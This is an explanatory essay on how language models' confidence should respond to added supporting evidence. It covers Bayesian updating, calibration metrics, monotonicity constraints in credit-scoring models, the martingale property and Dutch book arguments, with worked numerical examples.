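# Does more supporting evidence make a language model more confident, and should it?

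## What counts as supporting evidence, and how a model's confidence is measured

Language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write by assigning probabilities to possible next pieces of text. Users often want a different probability, which is how likely an answer is to be right. This is called the model's confidence. It is measured from 0 to 1 and helps users decide whether to act on an answer, look it up or pass the question to a person. A model seldom starts with all the information it needs, and its confidence may rise, fall or stay the same when it opens another document or gets another hint.

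An engineer asks a model why a pump failed, and the model puts the probability of a worn bearing at 20%. This is its prior, the probability before it sees a given piece of evidence. The model then reads an inspection report that mentions metal particles in the oil. Suppose such particles appear in 80% of failures caused by a worn bearing and 20% of failures with other causes. The report is then four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, so its likelihood ratio is 4.

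The easiest way to combine the two numbers is to turn the prior into odds, the probability of the claim divided by the probability of its negation. Here that is 0.2/0.8, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then takes one multiplication:

$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio}$$

Multiplying the prior odds of 1/4 by the oil report's ratio of 4 gives odds of 1, or a probability of 50%. This is the posterior, the probability after the evidence. Suppose a vibration log also has a ratio of 4 and is independent of the oil report, meaning that for any one cause of failure, particles make the vibration neither more nor less likely. The log then raises the odds from 1 to 4, and the probability from 50% to 80%.

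Counting cases gives the same result. Of 100 failures, 20 involve a worn bearing and 80 do not. Particles appear in 16 of the 20 and in 16 of the 80, so half the failures with particles are bearing failures. If the vibration then appears in 12 of the first 16 and 3 of the other 16, bearings account for 12 cases out of 15, which is 80%. (A third finding of the same strength would take the model only to 94%. Equal evidence multiplies the odds equally; it does not add equal steps of probability.)

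Supporting evidence is information with a likelihood ratio above 1, given what the model already has. If the vibration log merely repeats the inspection report, its ratio is 1 and confidence should stay at 50%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) uses the same criterion and gives an example in which strong support still leaves a hypothesis improbable. About 2.4 million of the 275 million Americans alive on 1 January 2000 died during that year, so a randomly chosen one had a 0.9% chance of dying. Learning that the person was 75 or older is strong support, with a likelihood ratio of about 10, but it raises the probability to only 8.2%.

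Evidence can strongly support a claim that remains improbable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on confirmation distinguishes "relevance", which means the evidence raises the claim's probability, from "firmness", which means that probability is high. A positive test for a rare disease can greatly raise the probability of illness while the patient most likely remains healthy. A model that reads the test result and still reports low confidence that the patient is ill may have handled the evidence correctly.

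### Three things "more confident" can mean

The pump example tracked one fixed claim. Most experiments with language models instead ask for an answer at each stage and measure confidence in that answer, which may change when the next piece of evidence arrives. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, used a guessing game in which the clues to a secret city (Bogor, in Indonesia) arrive one by one: it is in Asia, it is inland, it is tropical, it is in Southeast Asia. A sensible first guess might be Tokyo, which the second clue rules out. The first confidence score is then about Tokyo and the second about another city, so comparing them does not show how confidence in either answer changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore also measured confidence in the true answer at every stage.

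A third quantity describes the whole set of possible answers. Entropy measures how widely probability spreads over them:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and 1 bit when two answers have half each. *Read Your Own Mind* (Podolak and Verma, 2025) uses the example of Charles Babbage's birthplace. If a model assigns 90% probability to Cambridge and 10% to London, the entropy is 0.47 bits.

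Biographers usually say that Babbage came from London. Suppose a model starts from that 90/10 split, with London at 10%, and reads a document that is nine times as probable if Babbage came from London as if he did not. The odds on London rise from 1:9 to 1:1. A second, independent document of the same strength raises them to 9:1.

| | At the start | After one document | After two documents |
|---|---|---|---|
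| Probability of London | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Confidence in the leading answer | 90% (Cambridge) | 50% (a tie) | 90% (London) |
| Entropy | 0.47 bits | 1 bit | 0.47 bits |

Every document supported London, and the probability of London rose each time. Confidence in the leading answer fell by 40 points after the first document and recovered after the second, while entropy rose and then fell. Someone who recorded only the leading answer's confidence would conclude that good evidence had made the model less confident after one document and had made no difference after two, though neither result would be a fault in the model.

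### Reading a number from a model

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for an answer and the probability that the answer is correct. This works with any model, including commercial ones whose internals are closed. However, the stated probability is itself generated text, and it tends to cluster near the top of the scale. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) builds on earlier work which found that instruction-tuned models of 3 to 9 billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) shows similar clustering in much larger models. It reports a chart-reading quiz run on several flagship models, in which GPT-5.6-sol stated 97.9% confidence on average and got 97.1% of the items right, while Gemini-3.1-Pro stated 97.8% and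 got 84.3% right. A user could not have told from these nearly identical confidence averages which model to trust more.

Asking a model for its confidence can work better when the model reasons first. Podolak and Verma tested DeepSeek R1-32B, a mid-sized reasoning model, on 270 questions. They scored its stated confidence by how often a right answer received a higher number than a wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. The score was 0.56 without any reasoning and 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning (a token is a word or part of one). They suggest that the stated number summarizes the alternatives that came up during the reasoning, rather than reporting a confidence the model already had. This was a small test of one model, but it does mean that two studies can both ask for a percentage and measure rather different things, depending on how much the model reasons first.

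Token probabilities measure confidence without relying on the model to report it. The experimenter looks at the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer, usually averaged so that long answers don't score lower because of their length. Companies often withhold these figures for commercial models, as ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *ConfidenceBench*. Another problem is that the probability of an answer depends on the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, held each answer fixed, and changed only the preceding prompt. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. In 8 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, this change reversed whether token probabilities or the model's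 stated confidence numbers were better calibrated.

That result complicates studies of added evidence, because adding evidence also adds text. A token score can change because the evidence bears on the claim or because the prompt looks different. To tell these apart, researchers need a control that adds text but no extra information.

In a true-or-false probe, the experimenter shows the model a proposed answer, asks whether it is correct, and records the probability of the reply "True", written P(True). The experimenter can ask about any claim, including one the model would not have offered, so the probe is well suited to tracking confidence in a fixed claim. But the apparent source of the answer affects the result. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families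 the same questions and answers, presenting each answer once as the model's own reply and once as a user's suggestion. When the answer was presented as the model's own, P(True) was 16 points higher on average, stated percentages were 18 points higher, and ratings in words such as "very high" were 27 points higher.

Zhang and colleagues use a variant, P(Sufficient), in which they ask the model whether the information so far is enough to make its answer the only correct one. If the city is Bogor, someone who guesses it after the clue "Asia" is right but doesn't have sufficient evidence. P(True) should depend on how likely Bogor is, while P(Sufficient) should stay close to zero until the clues have eliminated the other cities, so the two should differ for most of the game.

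The remaining method is to ask the model the same question many times, with some randomness in the replies, and count how often the same answer comes back. If 18 samples out of 20 agree, confidence is 0.9. Researchers can also group the samples by meaning and compute the entropy over the groups, which they call semantic entropy. In Podolak and Verma's test it scored 0.88, better than stated confidence did with a comparable amount of computation. Agreement cannot detect a mistake that the model makes every time. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 50 samples per question from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. GPT-4.1 agreed with itself at least 80% of the time on 77% of the entries, and in 48% of those the majority answer was wrong. Higher agreement still went with more correct answers in all twelve combinations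 of model, prompt and test, though never strongly.

These methods measure different things, so it is not surprising that they disagree. A token probability is the chance of producing certain words after a certain text, sample agreement is the chance of arriving at a certain answer, and a stated number is text the model writes about correctness. Only good training or luck would make any of them equal the probability of being right. Ding compared three of them on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1-mini and found correlations with correctness of 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True), but the margins of error were too wide to show which method was best.

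Whether a model appears to become more or less confident can depend on how confidence is measured, so a claim about the change is incomplete unless it specifies the measure. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o explanations that reached the right answer by guesswork or vague memory. Token probabilities and agreement between samples rose slightly, but GPT-4o's stated confidence on science questions fell from 0.925 to 0.902.

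### Scoring the numbers

A model is calibrated if its answers at 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time, and likewise at every other level. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\right|$$

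The Brier score skips the bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence $p_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower is better for both, but they reward different things. Suppose two models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives 90% to five answers, all of them right, and 50% to the other five, of which two are right. Model B gives 70% to everything. B's ECE is zero, since 70% of its answers are right. A's is 0.1, because it was 10 points too low in one bin and 10 points too high in the other. On the Brier score A wins easily, with 0.13 against 0.21. A's numbers tell a user which answers to check, and B's do not. (The ECE is also sensitive to the bins. Put all of A's answers into one wide bin and its error disappears.)

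Forecasters get their best expected Brier score by reporting what they believe, such as 70% for an answer they think has a 70% chance of being right. Guessing at random on a four-option question and reporting 25% confidence gives an expected score of 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues used that as a baseline for 15 models on 200 private questions, and five of the models did worse. They also stress that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not the best calibrated, but its Brier score and that of the top scorer, Claude Opus 4.6, both round to 0.103. The five models that did worse than the baseline are better evidence that accuracy does not guarantee usable confidence. A model can also be relatively well calibrated without being accurate. On the proof task in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 had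 an ECE of 0.13, among the lowest there, but an accuracy of only 41%.

### Coherent and correct

Both scores need an answer key. Coherence can be checked without one, because it depends only on whether a model's probabilities fit together under the rules of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes someone with a confidence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation. The two add up to 1.05 instead of 1, and a person who bet at those prices would pay 105 dollars for a certain return of 100. Language models can be even less coherent. Podolak and Verma mention an earlier finding that a model may answer a question with "A" at 100% confidence on one run and "B" at 95% on another.

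Lowering 0.30 to 0.25 makes the probabilities coherent but doesn't guarantee that they are accurate. The pump model could correctly multiply its odds by 4 and still be badly wrong if the particles came from a contaminated oil can or if its initial 20% was a poor estimate. A model can also violate the rules of probability slightly and be close to the truth on every claim.

The title contains two questions, one descriptive and one normative. Researchers can test whether more supporting evidence makes a language model more confident by choosing a model, a claim and a way to measure confidence, then adding evidence and measuring the change. Whether it should become more confident depends on a standard, and researchers disagree on which to use. Some want confidence to rise as support accumulates, a requirement known as monotonicity. Others want confidence to follow Bayes' rule, whether it rises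 or falls. This implies the martingale property, meaning that the average of a model's possible later beliefs must equal its present one. A third group would score confidence against the truth, regardless of how it changed as evidence was added.

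## The view that confidence should rise as supporting evidence is added

The simplest argument for monotonicity is that, by definition, evidence supports a claim only if it raises the claim's probability, given what the reasoner already knows. Kim and colleagues apply this definition to language models as the "confirmation assumption". If a model reads the oil report, writes that metal particles point to a worn bearing, and still puts the probability of a worn bearing at 20%, its explanation is inconsistent with its probability. Kim and colleagues add that stronger evidence for a claim should produce higher confidence than weaker evidence does.

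The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Bayesian epistemology notes that favourable evidence raises confidence in a claim unless that confidence starts at zero. Confidence also can't rise if it is already at 100%. This upper limit matters in practice because many models state near-maximum confidence before they have seen any evidence.

This argument is hard to reject, but it is nearly a tautology. Anyone who accepts the definition must accept that recognised support raises confidence in the claim it supports. The definition can't settle whether a particular document is support.

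### Information lowers uncertainty on average

Information theory offers an argument that does not require anyone to label the evidence in advance. Let Y be the unknown answer and X a piece of information that has not yet arrived. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the entropy that will remain after X arrives, averaged over the possible results according to how likely they are. It never exceeds the entropy at the start:

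$$H(Y \mid X) \le H(Y)$$

The two entropies are equal only if X and Y are independent. The proof in the lecture notes *Some Useful Information Inequalities* shows that their difference is the mutual information of X and Y, which is never negative.

The words "on average" are essential. Before the oil report, the probability of a worn bearing is 20%. The report will show particles in 32% of failures and none in the other 68%.

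| | How often | Probability of a worn bearing | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the report | | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| Particles found | 32% | 50% | 1.00 bit |
| No particles found | 68% | 6% | 0.32 bits |
| Average after the report | | | 0.54 bits |

The report removes 0.18 bits of uncertainty on average, but an engineer who does find particles is less certain of the cause than before, even though the particles support the bearing claim. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction: the information gained from one result can be negative even though the expected gain never is. The paper applies the same formula to prompts, where X is some added context, such as a clarification from the user or a worked example, and the gain is the average drop in the entropy of the model's answers.

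For a language model, the guarantee also requires that the model's answer probabilities without the context equal the average of its probabilities with each possible context. A coherent reasoner meets this condition automatically, but a language model may not, because it computes each set of probabilities from a different prompt. The inequality therefore gives a reason to expect uncertainty to fall in a coherent model, but it doesn't show that any actual model will behave that way.

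### Why a rising signal would be useful

Zhang and colleagues argue that a useful confidence signal should rise over a cooperative dialogue, because each turn leaves the model with at least as much information as before. They say confidence should "typically" not fall from one turn to the next, which allows for occasional dips. They also ask that confidence be calibrated.

Zhang and colleagues also had to design dialogues in which confidence could reasonably be expected to rise. If two models play an ordinary guessing game, the questioner may ask irrelevant or misleading questions early on, and confidence may stall or fall for good reason. The researchers therefore gave the secret answer to one model, the Hinter, which had to provide a helpful hint at every turn. A second model, the Guesser, made its best guess and reported whether other answers still fitted the hints. The dialogue ended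 when the guess was right and the Guesser reported that no other answer fitted. They discarded dialogues that never reached that point, which left 226 secret items for a game of twenty questions and 223 secret cities.

Every remaining dialogue therefore starts with many candidates and ends with one, so a confidence signal that doesn't rise from beginning to end is flawed. The argument for monotonicity is about as strong as it can be for these dialogues, but it is weaker when a customer changes the subject or corrects an earlier statement. Zhang and colleagues say their dialogues leave out topic shifts, repairs and mixed intents, among other things. They also exclude conversations in which a user pushes the model toward a wrong answer.

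The practical argument is that a user, or an AI agent working alone, should be able to use confidence to decide when to ask a question, search or act. Suppose an agent searches until its confidence in an answer reaches 80%, then acts. Its confidence is 60% at first, 85% after one supporting document and 70% after a second, independent one. The agent would act if it checked its confidence after the first document but keep searching if it checked only after reading both, so more support would make it less willing to act. If confidence fell with every supporting document, the agent might never stop searching.

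Nguyen-Hien and colleagues object that most work on uncertainty uses it only to accept or reject an answer. A request such as "Write a post announcing a new post-doc position" is uncertain because it leaves out the length, the tone and the audience. Refusing would be silly when one question could supply them. They suggest choosing the question whose answer would remove the most uncertainty, which works only if the model's uncertainty moves in the right direction when the answer arrives. (Accurate probabilities at every stage would serve the agent just as well, so this is an argument for monotonicity as a property of usable signals, and a weaker one for making it a separate requirement.)

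### Monotone models

In some fields, developers build monotonicity into the model. Liu, Han and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, give the usual definition. Divide the inputs into $x_\alpha$, the features with a known direction, and $x_{\neg\alpha}$, all the others. A model $f$ is monotone in $x_\alpha$ if

$$f(x_\alpha, x_{\neg\alpha}) \le f(x'_\alpha, x_{\neg\alpha}) \quad \text{whenever } x_\alpha \le x'_\alpha$$

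Here $x_\alpha \le x'_\alpha$ means that every chosen feature is at least as high in the second case as in the first. The other features stay the same.

Suppose a lender estimates the risk of default from two features. One is $u$, the share of a credit card limit that the borrower is using, and the other is $m$, the number of missed payments. Both should push the risk up. Compare two models:

$$A = 0.05 + 0.40u + 0.15m - 0.30um$$

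$$B = 0.05 + 0.20u + 0.10m + 0.10um$$

| Borrower | Risk from model A | Risk from model B |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of limit used, no missed payments | 13% | 9% |
| 80% of limit used, no missed payments | 37% | 21% |
| 20% of limit used, two missed payments | 31% | 33% |
| 80% of limit used, two missed payments | 19% | 57% |

Under model A, a borrower with two missed payments could cut the estimated risk from 31% to 19% by running up the card balance. Under model B, doing so would not lower the estimate. A monotone model may rate either borrower in the middle two rows as the higher risk, because one uses more of the limit and the other has missed more payments.

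Someone who tested model A only on borrowers with no missed payments would have seen risk rise with card use, as it should. Liu and colleagues found a subtler failure in a network trained on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending. For one person, the score rose with each of four features when they varied that feature alone. But they also found a hypothetical person with lower values on those features who was otherwise identical but had a higher score. Checking one feature at a time around one case can therefore miss this kind of failure.

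Non-negative weights are the most direct way to rule such cases out. A neural network repeatedly multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes the sums through simple functions. If no weight is negative and those functions never decrease, raising an input cannot lower the output. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) has a short proof for one design. If $x \le y$ in every coordinate and no entry of $W$ is negative, then $Wx + b \le Wy + b$, and taking the maximum of each side preserves the order. (A feature that should lower the risk, such as income, enters with its sign reversed.)

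*Size and depth of monotone neural networks* (2022) calls this restriction natural, but Liu and colleagues point out that networks with non-negative weights and the common ReLU function are always convex, so they cannot represent a risk that rises and then levels off. The design in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* removes this limitation by combining several maxima with a final minimum.

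Lattice networks store outputs at the corners of a grid and interpolate between them. The four rows of the table can serve as the corners of a small lattice. Model B's values rise along every edge, so the interpolated values are monotone too, whereas model A's values fall along two edges. Decision trees need a different method. Koklev (2025) explains in *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* that XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used libraries that combine many small trees, restrict which splits a tree can make and limit the predictions at the ends of its branches. If a split separates low card use from high card use, the predicted risk on the high side cannot be lower.

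*Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes designs with built-in monotonicity from methods that only encourage it during training. Liu and colleagues use the second approach but add a guarantee. They train an ordinary network with a penalty for negative slopes, then use an optimisation program to find the lowest slope over the allowed range of inputs, or a lower bound on it. If that number is zero or more, the network is certified as monotonic. Otherwise, they increase the penalty and train again.

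Lenders have several reasons to want this. *Learned Monotone Recurrent Features in Governed Credit Scoring* (2026) reports that validation teams would reject a scorecard in which higher card use lowers the estimated risk, however well it fits the data. Borrowers can also exploit a violation. *How to address monotonicity for model risk management?* (2023) describes a model under which an applicant a month late with a payment could improve their score by waiting another month to pay. Lenders must explain why they refuse an application, and *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition* (2022) argues that models with such violations cannot provide reasonable explanations.

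The loss of accuracy is usually small. Koklev compared constrained and unconstrained trees on five credit datasets using AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter. The constraints lowered AUC by roughly zero to 2.9%, and typically by less than 0.2% on large datasets. Koklev constrained only the features whose direction was clear, so these results may not hold for arbitrary constraints.

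Even lenders make exceptions to the rule that more open loans mean more risk. *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?* (2026) notes that scorecards commonly exempt borrowers with no loans at all, because they have little or no repayment history. *Measuring Learned Monotone Temporal Aggregation at Matched Admissibility* (2026) stresses that monotonicity constrains the direction of an effect but not calibration, and that a monotone score can still treat groups unfairly.

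### Why developers usually test text models for monotonicity

All of these methods need inputs that can be ordered, such as the number of missed payments, but two inspection reports have no such order. A longer prompt may contain everything in a shorter one, but the extra sentence might be evidence against the claim or retract what came before ("the oil sample came from a different pump"). Language models convert text into long lists of numbers, and a higher number in one position does not mean stronger evidence, so making all the weights non-negative would not make confidence rise with support.

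Researchers can rank evidence by strength themselves. Kim and colleagues prompted language models to write pairs of explanations for the same answer, with one meant to be stronger, for example because it cited a reputable source instead of an anonymous post, or a controlled experiment instead of a witness. The ranking then depends on the researchers' judgement about what makes evidence stronger, and on whether the models wrote what the prompt asked for.

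Developers can also build monotonicity into a later step, after a model has turned the text into scores. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, asked models to write arguments for and against a claim and rate the strength of each from 0 to 1. A fixed formula then combined the ratings. For supporters with strengths $v_1$ to $v_n$, the joint strength is

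$$S = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n}(1 - v_i)$$

The formula combines the attackers in the same way. If the supporters are stronger than the attackers, the claim's score rises from its starting value toward 1. The fraction of the remaining distance it covers equals the difference in strength.

If a claim starts at 0.5 and has one supporter at 0.6 and one attacker at 0.4, the difference is 0.2 and the score rises to 0.6. Another supporter at 0.5 brings the joint support to 0.8 and the score to 0.7. No added supporter can lower the score. Across seven models, including Mixtral and GPT-4o mini, this method was about as accurate at judging claims as ordinary step-by-step reasoning. However, the guarantee covers only the final calculation. The model still identifies the arguments and rates their strength. If the second supporter had only reworded the first, the score would still have risen.

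*Latent Debate* (2025) proves a similar property for another way of combining arguments. *LiSA* (2026), a method for adapting AI safety rules over time, computes a cautious confidence score from the numbers of cases for and against a stored item. This score never falls as the number of supporting cases rises.

When a model reads the text and produces the confidence itself, researchers usually test it. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, treat monotonicity as one of many rules that related answers should obey. For example, forecasts of the 100-metre world record for successive years should never get slower. One violation proves that at least one of the answers is wrong, but for most rules it is difficult to show that a model never violates them. They call this a form of metamorphic testing, a software-testing method that checks how the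 outputs of several runs relate to one another. They applied it to sports forecasts and bail decisions.

Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, tested a related requirement, that a model should be no less confident on a question that is strictly easier. They compared a model's confidence on two-step questions, such as where a certain book's author was born, with its confidence on the second step alone when it was given the correct answer to the first. Qwen-30B-A3B-Thinking was less confident on the easier version for 31% of the questions when they measured confidence by agreement between samples.

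Some of those violations may be reasonable. If a model is confident that the author is one person and then learns that it is someone else, whose birthplace it doesn't know, its confidence should fall. The 31% therefore does not measure incoherence alone. The model's directly reported confidence produced only 4.9% violations, but Matta and colleagues attribute this to scores that were close to the maximum on nearly every question. If so, the low rate does not show that reported confidence tracks the evidence.

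### Measuring a rise with Kendall's tau

A test over many turns needs a number for how consistently confidence rises. Zhang and colleagues use Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of turns in a dialogue. A pair is rising if the later turn has higher confidence and falling if it has lower confidence. For a dialogue with $L$ turns,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{rising pairs} - \text{falling pairs}}{L(L-1)/2}$$

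The denominator is the total number of pairs, including ties, which add nothing to the numerator. Tau ranges from −1, when confidence falls every time, to 1, when it rises every time.

Suppose confidence over five turns is 0.30, 0.45, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.70. Of the ten pairs of turns, confidence rises in eight, falls in one (0.45 to 0.40) and ties in one (the last two turns). Tau is (8 − 1)/10, or 0.7.

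| Confidence over five turns | Rising | Falling | Tied | Tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30, 0.45, 0.40, 0.70, 0.70 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.7 |
| 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.40, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 4 | 0 | 6 | 0.4 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Tau ignores the size of the changes, so the second row gets a perfect score even though confidence rises by only four points in total. Confidence in the third row never falls, so it satisfies monotonicity, and the jump may be right if the second clue settled the question. The row still scores only 0.4 because of the ties. A low tau can therefore mean that confidence fell or that it levelled off, and you need the confidence curve to tell which.

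A high tau is ambiguous too, because a score that only counted the turns would get a perfect 1. So Zhang and colleagues also tested placebo turns, which lengthen the conversation without adding relevant information.

### What the view has to assume

Monotonicity is a sound requirement only if someone has correctly identified the support. In lending, specialists fix the direction of each feature's effect before training. With text, a researcher or another model usually labels each document, and the label may be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on confirmation suggests checking whether the absence of a finding would count against the claim, as it must if the finding supports the claim. It gives the example of a psychiatrist who would treat a child's report of abuse as evidence of a suspect's guilt, and would also treat the child's failure to report abuse as evidence of guilt,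 when at most one of the two can support it.

The claim must also stay fixed. In the city game, monotonicity applies to the model's confidence in Bogor, not in its successive guesses, provided that each clue supports Bogor given the earlier ones.

The last assumption is that the items have no hidden dependence. The support from two items together is the support from the first plus the support from the second *given the first*. A model that counts a copy of the oil report as new evidence raises its confidence from 50% to 80%, which satisfies monotonicity but is wrong. Dependence can also make two findings that each support a claim alone count against it together. Someone who labels the documents one at a time will miss both problems.

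## The view that confidence should follow Bayes' rule in either direction

Monotonicity allows a model to count a copy of the oil report as new evidence, but Bayes' rule does not. On this view, confidence should move exactly as much as the evidence warrants, whether up, down or not at all. This requirement is stricter than monotonicity and includes rising with support as only one case.

Philosophers call the rule for a single update "conditionalization." The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) explains that someone who learns E should give any claim the probability they previously gave it on the assumption that E is true. Before reading the oil report, the pump model gave a worn bearing a 50% probability if there were particles in the oil, so it should give 50% after reading that there are. Moving from 20% to 25% would satisfy monotonicity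 but be too small an update, and moving to 90% would be too large.

### Why the direction of change should be unpredictable

Let H be the claim and E the evidence. H can be true together with E or true without it, so its probability is the sum of two parts:

$$P(H) = P(H \text{ and } E) + P(H \text{ and not } E)$$

Each part equals the probability of that evidence times the probability of H given that evidence:

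$$P(H) = P(H \mid E)\,P(E) + P(H \mid \text{not } E)\,P(\text{not } E)$$

The law of total probability states that P(H) = P(H|E)P(E) + P(H|not E)P(not E). P(H) is the prior, and P(H|E) and P(H|not E) are the posteriors that a Bayesian would hold after seeing E and after not seeing it. The average posterior, weighted by how likely each result is, therefore equals the prior, which is called the martingale property.

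In the pump example, the oil report has a 32% chance of raising the probability of a worn bearing from 20% to 50%, and a 68% chance of lowering it to 5.9%. The weighted average is

$$0.32 \times 0.50 + 0.68 \times 0.059 = 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20$$

The model has a 32% chance of gaining 30 percentage points of confidence and a 68% chance of losing about 14, so its expected change is about zero. With a prior of 95% and the same report, it would have a 77% chance of gaining just under 4 points and a 23% chance of losing about 12. A reasoner who is already confident loses much more confidence when a prediction fails than it gains when one comes true.

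Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, named this principle in the essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. If you expected the evidence to raise your confidence on average, you should have raised it already. Yudkowsky illustrates a violation of the principle with the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631. A wicked life counted as proof that the accused was a witch, and so did a virtuous one, because witches were thought to pretend to be good. Spee had been confessor to many of the condemned and could see that the accused were found guilty whatever the evidence. Someone who attended a single trial would have heard only one of these arguments.

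The same problem can arise with a language model. Suppose its confidence in a worn bearing goes from 20% to 50% if the report finds particles, and from 20% to 30% if it doesn't. The first change is right, but the two together are inconsistent with starting at 20%. With a 32% chance of finding particles, the average posterior is 0.32 × 0.50 + 0.68 × 0.30, or about 36%, so the model should have been at 36% before it opened the report. A model whose confidence in a claim rises whatever it reads is incoherent, but you can't tell this from one conversation. You need to show it both versions of the report or look for a pattern over many cases. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) look for such a pattern by checking whether a model's starting belief predicts how that belief will change.

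The property applies only to a fixed claim. If the pump model had started at 50% for a worn bearing, a report of particles would raise that probability to 80%. A report of no particles would lower it to 20%, which puts "some other cause" at 80%. The model's confidence in its leading answer would rise from 50% to 80% in both cases, and the model would still be coherent.

The average must also use the model's own probabilities, under which the expected change in confidence is zero. Someone who already knows the answer, such as an engineer who has taken the pump apart, can often expect the model's confidence to move toward the truth. If the bearing is worn, the report will show particles 80% of the time, and the model's average posterior will be 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.059, or 41%. If the bearing is fine, the average will be 15%. Zhang and colleagues likewise had reason to look for rising confidence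 in the secret city, because the Hinter knew the city and chose clues that pointed to it.

### The betting argument

In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey suggested one reason why anyone's probabilities should obey these rules, and Bruno de Finetti developed it. Incoherent probabilities can commit a person to bets that lose money whatever happens, as with the person who paid 105 dollars for a certain return of 100. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets out the theorem that if someone's betting prices break the rules of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees a loss. It also sets out the converse, that no such set exists if the prices obey the rules, given some restrictions on the bets, such as a finite number of them.

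That argument covers probabilities held at one time. David Lewis extended it to changes over time, and the pump can show how. Suppose the model puts a worn bearing at 50% if there are particles, but a bookmaker knows that it will actually jump to 60% when it reads about them. The bookmaker offers three bets:

1. Before the report, the model sells for $50 a ticket that pays $100 if the bearing is worn. They cancel this sale if there are no particles.
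2. The model also pays $3.20 for a ticket that pays $10 if there are particles.
3. If there are particles, the model pays $60 for a ticket that pays $100 if the bearing is worn.

If there are no particles, the model has lost $3.20. If there are, it wins $10 on the small ticket but loses $10 by buying back for $60 the ticket it sold for $50, so it still loses $3.20. Every price was fair by the model's own probabilities at the time. In *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, Talbott (2008) gives a similar example in which the bettor always loses two cents.

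These arguments have well-known weaknesses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an incoherent person can refuse to bet, or may never meet a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them. The same prices would guarantee them a profit if the bookmaker took the other side. People may also accept two bets separately but not together. For example, someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus could sensibly risk $2 on either bet but not on both. And most language models aren't betting at all. A more defensible version of the argument treats the loss as a symptom of evaluating the bets inconsistently, because the person considers each price fair when the whole package cannot be. They are inconsistent even if they never lose money.

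The version for changes over time has a further limitation. Gallow (2019), in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import*, notes that its theorems rest on substantial assumptions about which evidence might arrive. In the oil example, the model knew the report's two possible results and the probability of each, but a model that opens an unfamiliar document has no list of what it might find or how probable each possibility is.

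### The accuracy argument

Another argument for coherence rests on accuracy rather than money. Suppose a model gives 0.6 to a claim and 0.6 to its negation. Exactly one of the two is true, so one number is off by 0.4 and the other by 0.6. The summed squared error is 0.16 + 0.36 = 0.52, whichever is true. Giving 0.5 to each would reduce the error to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50. The coherent forecast is more accurate in both cases, so recognizing that it is better requires no knowledge of the claim.

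This works for any two numbers that don't add up to 1. If they add up to $1 + e$, subtracting $e/2$ from each lowers the summed squared error by $e^2/2$, whether the claim is true or false. For 0.6 and 0.6, $e$ is 0.2 and the error falls by 0.02.

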